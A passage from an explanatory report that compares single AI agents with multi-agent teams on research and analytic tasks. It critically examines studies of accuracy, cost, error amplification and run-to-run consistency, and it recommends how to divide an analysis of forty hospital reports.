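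The predictions were also less accurate for newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, the predictive model forecast that hybrid teams would do best, but centralised or decentralised teams did. The threshold was more accurate than these predictions. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of tasks alone and 48% with its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

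### The seventeenfold error

The preprint claims that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate, from the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how much more often teams fail. Independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often.

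Error amplification did not predict success by itself either. Kim and colleagues report a narrower effect in the journal: amplified errors did more damage on tasks where the single agent was already doing well (*p* = 0.030). That is plausible, because a team has more to lose on those tasks, but the evidence comes from only six benchmarks.

Compute was also less equal than it looks. Kim and colleagues say that all the systems had the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt, but single agents took 7.2 turns on average, independent teams 11.4 and hybrid teams 44.3. A single agent could take at most ten steps, whereas the three subagents in a centralised team could together take up to 45. Hybrid teams succeeded almost as often as single agents but, by the preprint's measure, had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used nearly five times as many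 tokens. Presumably the matched token count covered only part of what they read and wrote.

This weakens the case for teams on finance questions, where a single agent with more steps might have found more. On PlanCraft, teams did much worse despite taking more turns, so the case against them there is stronger.

### Teams designed by software

Some frameworks design a team of agents automatically, choosing the agents, their roles and the order of work. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six such frameworks with a simple vote among five answers from one model. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

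The vote was usually better and much cheaper. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 83.9% with the vote for $67, while the framework MAS-Zero scored 71.6% for $1,370. But the vote sometimes gained little for its extra cost, as a single GPT-5 answer scored 83.3% on the same benchmark for $13.

But in at least eight of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, one or more frameworks beat the vote. The clearest gains came on very hard maths questions, where GPT-5 scored 33.9% with the vote and 38.2% with MAS-Zero, which cost eleven times as much. MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6% on the same questions and cost only a quarter more than the vote. On science questions, DyLAN beat the vote with two of the four models and cost less.

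Picking the best of six frameworks after seeing the results overstates how well the frameworks perform. The paper's table overstates the vote's performance, because it gives the vote's best score across several sets of runs. The paper's cost figures also include the search for a good design, which some frameworks do once and could spread over a larger job.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then examined what the frameworks had built and found that half of AFlow's 14 final designs gave the same prompt to a model three times and combined the answers. DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5. Replacing its physicist, chemist and biologist with identical "assistants" raised accuracy on science questions from 53.4% to 54.4%, a difference too small to mean much. In MAS-Zero, the agent that picked the final answer favoured whichever candidate came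 first. Much of the apparent teamwork therefore used extra compute to repeat one agent's work.

### A team designed by people

To test whether the tasks were at fault, Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote 588 problems that should suit a team. Each problem gives daily share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors, and asks, for example, which investor could first have reached a 1% profit. An agent has to find the trades, work out each investor's profit so far, calculate the price needed to reach the target, and search the price table for dates with that price. The calculations for one investor don't depend on those for another.

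The automated frameworks still rarely beat the vote, and they used a lot of compute when they did. The researchers' own design did much better with GPT-5. One agent turned the question into a structured list, a second found the relevant trades and prices, and a third did the calculations using only those extracts. An ordinary Python program ran these steps for all the investors in parallel and picked the winner.

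| Model | Vote of five | Cost | Expert design | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | $170 | 22.6% | $245 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | $15 | 36.1% | $5 |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | $478 | 96.5% | $555 |

GPT-4o gained nothing because it kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes under every design. Dividing the work well seems to help only if the model can do most of the individual steps.

The result shows how much a good design can add at similar cost, but not that the gain came from having several agents. The researchers knew the structure of every problem in advance, and the program handled the coordination and the final comparison. They did not test a single GPT-5 agent that followed the same steps with the same program, which would have separated the two explanations. The paper also gives conflicting figures for problem length, about 4,300 tokens on average in one place and more than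 50,000 in another, so it's hard to tell how much shorter contexts helped.

Most of the hospital job has a similar known structure, but someone, or some agent, would still have to notice the merger.

### Anthropic's change of advice

In January 2026 Anthropic advised developers to start with a single agent and add others only when they had evidence of a need. It said teams should divide the work by the context each part requires, not by type of work. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows what the feature is supposed to do. One of the three uses it recommended for a team was giving specialist agents their own tools and instructions.

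By October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) was advising customers to fold three kinds of subagent into the main agent: routers that decide where to send a request, planners, and subject specialists. The main agent can load instructions and tools when it needs them. In several comparisons at large companies, Anthropic found this arrangement frequently gave better results than either a team of subagents or one long prompt containing everything, and often cost less and responded faster.

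One customer had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single service and struggled to keep the service's tone consistent. Anthropic says companies often give every department its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart. It says that for many of the proposals it sees, one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would do most of the job.

Anthropic's default advice has changed more than its conditions for using subagents. It still recommends them when measurements show that a full context is hurting performance, when tasks can run in parallel in contexts that can then be discarded, and when one agent struggles with its tools or conflicting instructions. It also still uses them for checking and in its own research system. This advice is based on experience with customers, and the account of those comparisons includes no scores or sample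 sizes, though the advice is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that teams add less when the single agent is stronger.

### Whether anyone measured consistency

None of these studies measured how often repeated runs agree on the same task. Tran and Kiela measured accuracy on each question, with the randomness setting at zero for everything except the ensemble. Even that setting doesn't guarantee identical answers, so a second run might have given different results on some of the 72 questions that only the team got right and the 124 that only the single agent got right.

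Jwalapuram and colleagues ran most systems three times and reported how much the average score varied. With GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus, the spread was 0.6 points for the vote and 6.7 points for MAS-Zero. This suggests that MAS-Zero is less stable, but average scores can hide changes in individual answers. Software that designs its own team adds another source of variation. When ADAS, one of the six frameworks, searched for a design several times from different random starting points, the accuracy of its designs varied unpredictably, so an analyst could get a different team on each run.

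Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring internal coherence. They recorded logical contradictions, in which an agent calls something both true and false or draws a conclusion that violates its own premises. The rate was 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents, 9.1% for centralised teams, 11.5% for decentralised teams and 16.8% for independent teams. Agents may remove some contradictions by reviewing one another's work. However, hybrid teams made more cumulative calculation errors than single agents, 26.4% against 20.9% to 24.1%. These figures measure errors in the agents' reasoning, not whether the summary of a long report matches its table.

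A test of consistency would give each system the same total compute, run it several times on the same tasks, and report the share of tasks on which every run succeeded. It should also include a plain vote over repeated answers, and report accuracy alongside agreement between runs.

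## Evidence from analytic work: document review, coding of texts and research reports

Most of the experiments so far used puzzles, short questions or programming tasks with answers that a program can check. Analysts also have to apply the same criteria to the first document and the fortieth, trace each claim to a page, point out where sources conflict, and reach a result a colleague could reproduce. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) argue that social scientists should weigh replicability more heavily than benchmark scores when choosing a model. They recommend starting with small, open models and testing the whole procedure on a benchmark built for the task. A researcher can keep a copy of an open model, but a company can change or withdraw a closed one.

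Omissions are the hardest mistakes to see, because a summary can read just as well with items missing. Suppose eight of the forty hospitals report a rising infection rate, and the agent lists six, five of them correctly. Its *precision*, the share of listed items that belong there, is 83%. Its *recall*, the share of the correct items that the agent found, is 63%. The analyst can measure precision by checking the six listed reports, but she has to read the other 34 as well to measure recall. Many studies combine the two measures into a single score called F1, which is high only if both are high.

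### Sorting passages into categories

Researchers who study interviews or transcripts often label each passage with categories from a codebook, a practice called qualitative coding. Usually two people label the same passages separately and then discuss their disagreements, and agents can easily copy this procedure. *Disagreement as Data* (2026) gives the usual argument for using several agents, which is that a single agent can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so researchers divide the work among agents acting as coders, reviewers and adjudicators.

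Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, tested this on 579 passages from online maths tutoring that people had already labelled with eight codes, such as "Greetings" and "Guiding Feedback". Two agents coded each passage and discussed it, and a third settled any remaining disagreement. The study covered six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, three randomness settings and six pairings of personalities, such as a bold agent with an empathetic one.

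The single agent matched the human labels 85.5% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model, and the team matched them 81.6% to 90.0% of the time. The team was ahead with only one model, by 0.1 percentage points. Of 432 narrower comparisons, 70 showed a statistically significant difference, and 65 of those favoured the single agent. The five that favoured the team all came from one model on one code.

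These percentages overstate how well the coding worked, because most of the codes were rare. The human coders applied each code to about 7.6% of passages on average, so a coder that never applied any code would have matched them on roughly 92% of decisions. The comparison between the single agent and the team still holds because both used the same codes. The team made more model calls but was no more accurate. Li and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a single agent given a few worked examples beat a team at assessing student reflections.

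Agreement between agents is poor evidence of accuracy. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026), two GPT-4o mini agents coded tutoring dialogues, human-rights cases, interviews and medical abstracts. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was above 0.85 for every label, which researchers would normally consider excellent. However, their F1 score against the existing labels averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. Both agents were copies of one model with the randomness setting at zero, so they were almost certain to agree.

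Disagreement was a weak warning sign. Accuracy averaged 0.60 on passages where the agents disagreed or one of them was undecided. Accuracy was also lower with longer codebooks and longer passages. Harder codes tend to need longer descriptions, but Kim and Mitchell found no significant effect of complexity. Accuracy after discussion was higher where the agents had argued for longer and settled fewer disagreements. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguments over borderline passages clarify what a code covers.

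All these scores treat the human labels as correct. Liu and Tian (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested this assumption by having three trained people and five language-model systems apply a 72-item codebook to 2,560 messages from teachers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the people's labels overlapped by 0.52 with one another and by 0.30 with the models' labels. An expert then compared 855 pairs of human and model labellings without knowing which was which, and preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the model's version 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For several codes, the expert rejected an interpretation that all the human coders shared.

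This is one expert's judgment, but it suggests that a difference of one or two points in agreement with human coders is weak evidence about quality. In the hospital job, whether to count a grant as income is a similar question.

### Screening studies and extracting their results

A systematic review collects all the research on a question. Reviewers first screen thousands of titles and abstracts for relevance, then extract figures from the studies that remain. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) argues that using one model for each stage scales badly. Token use grows quickly, a wrong figure can lead to a wrong clinical decision, and the model's randomness makes the review hard to reproduce.

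*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that, with each of three language models, a team of agents outperformed a single prompt on reviews by epidemiologists. The team's best F1 scores were 0.776 for screening and 0.788 for extraction. The system also gives a reason for each screening decision and a source for each figure, so a person can check its work. But a single prompt is a weak baseline, because a single agent could also work in stages and record its sources.

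Huang and Lin (2026), in *LUMEN*, found that how much a team helped depended on the stage of the work. They tested screening on two collections of records that experts had already labelled, one with 10 relevant studies among 4,757 records and the other with 38 among 4,314. The team had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini screen the records separately, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled their disagreements. The table gives the results when undecided records counted as possibly relevant.

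| Screener | Relevant studies found, first collection | Relevant studies found, second collection | Records flagged for a person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 8 of 10 | 36 of 38 | 24% and 22% | $19.89 |
| GPT alone | 9 of 10 | 32 of 38 | 19% and 17% | $2.73 |
| Claude alone | 9 of 10 | 36 of 38 | 17% and 5% | $60.22 |
| Team | 9 of 10 | 36 of 38 | 28% and 24% | $22.90 |

The team found as many relevant studies as the best single model but left more records for a person to check. Huang and Lin conclude that a team makes screening worse, but these figures show only that it gives the reviewer more work. Each collection had a study that all four screeners missed, so no vote among them could have recovered it.

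For extraction, Gemini read each paper three times and GPT-5.4 settled the differences between the passes. Huang and Lin compared this method with a single pass by Gemini and a single pass by Claude Sonnet on five medical topics. They counted the outcomes for which the extracted data were consistent enough to combine into one statistical estimate. The three-pass method yielded 34 such outcomes, the single Gemini pass 22 and the single Claude pass 6. The three-pass method cost 2.6 to 3.9 times as much.

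The repeated passes also avoided a dangerous error. Published evidence shows that keyhole gallbladder surgery roughly doubles the odds of bile-duct complications (odds ratio 2.15), but the single Gemini pass gave an odds ratio of 0.88, which would mean the surgery slightly lowers them. The three-pass method got the direction of the effect right on all 13 outcomes that Huang and Lin could compare with published reviews.

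Huang and Lin did not check the figures one by one, so the larger number of analyses does not show that the figures were more accurate. On gallbladder surgery, the single Gemini pass drew on more studies for some outcomes, with 25 for mortality against nine for the three-pass method. The three-pass method therefore mainly increased the number of outcomes the review could cover, and it did so by repeating the work and settling differences, not by dividing the work.

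Claude did poorly because it copied each outcome's name exactly as the paper gave it, so one outcome could appear under several names and the program could not combine the results. The same thing would happen if one hospital agent returned an "operating deficit" and another a "net loss for the year". A shared list of names would help whether one agent or forty did the reading.

### Tracing requirements to code

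Software engineers often need to know which files carry out each requirement, such as letting a tourist leave feedback about a site. The job resembles document review because a missed file is invisible in the result. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, tested GPT-5 on three programs with 987 known links between requirements and files. They compared four methods:

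- A search picked the 20 files most similar in wording to a requirement, and the model judged each one.
- A single agent read the entire program for each requirement.
- A critic looked for wrong links in a single agent's list, and another agent revised the list.
- In a debate, one agent argued for links and another against them, and a judge decided.

Some runs used a cautious prompt, and others used a prompt that told the model to prefer false alarms to missed links. The table shows the combined results for the three programs.

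| Method | True links found, of 987 | False links reported |
|---|---|---|
| Search, cautious prompt | 401 | 560 |
| Single agent, cautious prompt | 473 | 700 |
| Single agent, broad prompt | 788 | 3,971 |
| Critic and reviser, broad prompt | 640 | 2,015 |
| Debate, cautious prompt | 571 | 1,170 |
| Debate, broad prompt | 682 | 2,380 |

With the broad prompt, the debate saved the engineer from checking 1,591 false links but lost 106 true ones, which improved precision and reduced recall. With the cautious prompt it did the opposite, finding 98 more true links and reporting 470 more false ones. Banerjee and colleagues' combined score, which gives recall more weight, was three to four points higher with the debate under both prompts.

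Changing the single agent's prompt made a bigger difference than adding agents, raising the number of true links it found from 473 to 788. A prompt between cautious and broad might have matched the debate, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test one, and they did not measure whether repeated runs agreed. The debate needed five calls per requirement and the single agent needed one, but they did not compare the debate with several single-agent runs.

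Their reading of the requirements shows that dividing the work creates a problem debate can't remove. In one of the programs, which handles medical records, 97 of 105 requirements described only part of a feature. The words that would have led to a file were often in a neighbouring requirement, but every method handled each requirement separately. The analyst's merger presents the same difficulty.

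### Anthropic's research system

The best-known figure in favour of teams for analysis comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). The system, in which a lead Claude Opus 4 agent directs Claude Sonnet 4 subagents that search in parallel, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. In one task, the team found all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

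Anthropic does not give the underlying scores, so the 90.2% improvement could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic estimates that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

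Its evidence for that comes from a different test, BrowseComp. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on that test, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. These figures do not show how much of the 90.2% gain came from extra tokens. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 also improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

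Early on, when the system's lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic responded by giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries. Human testers also noticed that the agents tended to choose web pages written to attract search traffic over academic papers and other better sources, a problem the automated tests had missed.

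After the research is finished, a separate agent finds and cites the passage that supports each claim, which makes the report easier to check. The citations show that a supporting passage exists, but not that the researching agent relied on it or which sources the agents never opened. Anthropic's evidence therefore mainly concerns coverage on broad questions, with models more than a year old, and includes no measure of agreement between runs.

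### Would a second run reach the same conclusion?

Repeated runs agree least when the agent has to decide where to look. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on a large Qwen model ten times on each of 20 research questions. Two runs on the same question gave different answers 62% of the time, and 24% of all answers were right.

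A separate experiment with a smaller Qwen model added randomness at only one step of the search. Two runs gave different answers 51% of the time when the randomness came at the beginning, where a choice affects everything the agent reads later, and 32% of the time when it came at the third step.

Zhai and colleagues then tried two remedies with the large model. One required the agent to write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format. The other generated several sets of search queries and kept only the queries that the sets had in common. The format reduced disagreement from 62% to 44%, the shared queries reduced it to 50%, and the two together reduced it to 38%. Using both also raised accuracy from 24% to 36%. These figures are rough because the test had only 20 questions, but they show that redundancy can help both before and after an agent has an answer.

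Long reports can overlap even less. In April 2026, Pykälä and Kaski gave Google's Deep Research the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times (*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, 2026). They compared the names in the reports, such as organisations, products and hacker groups, and the web addresses the reports cited. They measured overlap as the number of items two reports share divided by the number of different items in the two combined.

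The median overlap between two reports was 0.12 for names and just over 0.01 for citations. A typical report mentioned 162 names and cited 79 addresses, so two reports would share about 35 names and one or two addresses. Reports agreed most on governments and hacker groups, which are few and well known, and hardly at all on security products and techniques. New names of most kinds were still appearing at a steady rate in the tenth report.

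This result comes from one system and one prompt. Different web pages can support the same claim, and the web may have changed slightly between runs. Even so, an analyst who ran the question once could not know how much another run would have added. Zhai and colleagues found the reverse, with citations more stable than findings. This may be because their search tool returned consistent results for identical queries and their agent cited only about six sources per report.

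Runs can disagree even when the task involves no searching. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), each agent analysed the same 40 samples of simulated financial data three times, deciding whether investment returns were predictable. Two runs on identical data reached different conclusions 12% of the time with Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. With the open model Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed on only 30% of the samples, so two runs disagreed about 47% of the time, compared with 50% if each conclusion were decided by a coin toss.

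Agreement was higher when agents had a published method to follow. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the results of social-science papers by writing their own code. Two agent systems each attempted 20 papers three times. For more than 80% of the tables, the reproduction grades differed by at most one step between runs. That is a looser standard than identical numbers, and consistent grades don't show that the reproductions are accurate.

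None of these experiments compared one agent with several, so they do not show whether a team would make research more repeatable. A low pass^k (the chance that all *k* runs succeed) is a bigger problem for users on an open question than on a programming task, because an open question has no test to show which runs failed.

### Dividing the forty reports

Extracting the 400 facts is the part of the hospital job best suited to splitting, with one agent per report. Huang and Lin's results also support reading each report more than once and having another model resolve differences between the readings. Reading all forty reports three times would take about 1.6 million input tokens.

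Before extraction starts, the analyst or a single agent should read a few reports and write a short codebook. It should define an operating deficit, state which year to use and whether grants count as income, and fix the name of each measure. Every extracting agent then gets the same definitions. For each cell, the agent should give a page number and the hospital's own wording, so that the analyst can check how the agent applied the definition. The agents should also report any mergers or transferred wards.

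A single agent should reconcile the figures in one context. It can easily read all forty rows together, but it also needs access to the original reports. Once it has decided how to treat the merger, a program can calculate the totals and the ranking. One agent can then write the two-page summary from the finished table. Dividing the summary among several writers would save almost no reading and could introduce contradictions.

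If the analyst also wants to know why deficits rose across the region, the case for a team is stronger, because the agents may have to search news, government documents and staffing data as well as the reports. Anthropic's result suggests that parallel subagents would cover more of this material than one agent, though probably at a higher cost. The analyst could also run the search several times and pool the findings. She should check any cause that only one run found, because a vote would discard it even if it were real.

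The cells marked "not reported" need a separate check, because they give a reader no figure to question. If she picks 30 of them at random, searches those reports herself and finds no missed figure, the true share of missed figures could still be as high as about 10%. This is because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number checked. Checking 60 cells and finding no missed figure would lower the limit to about 5%.
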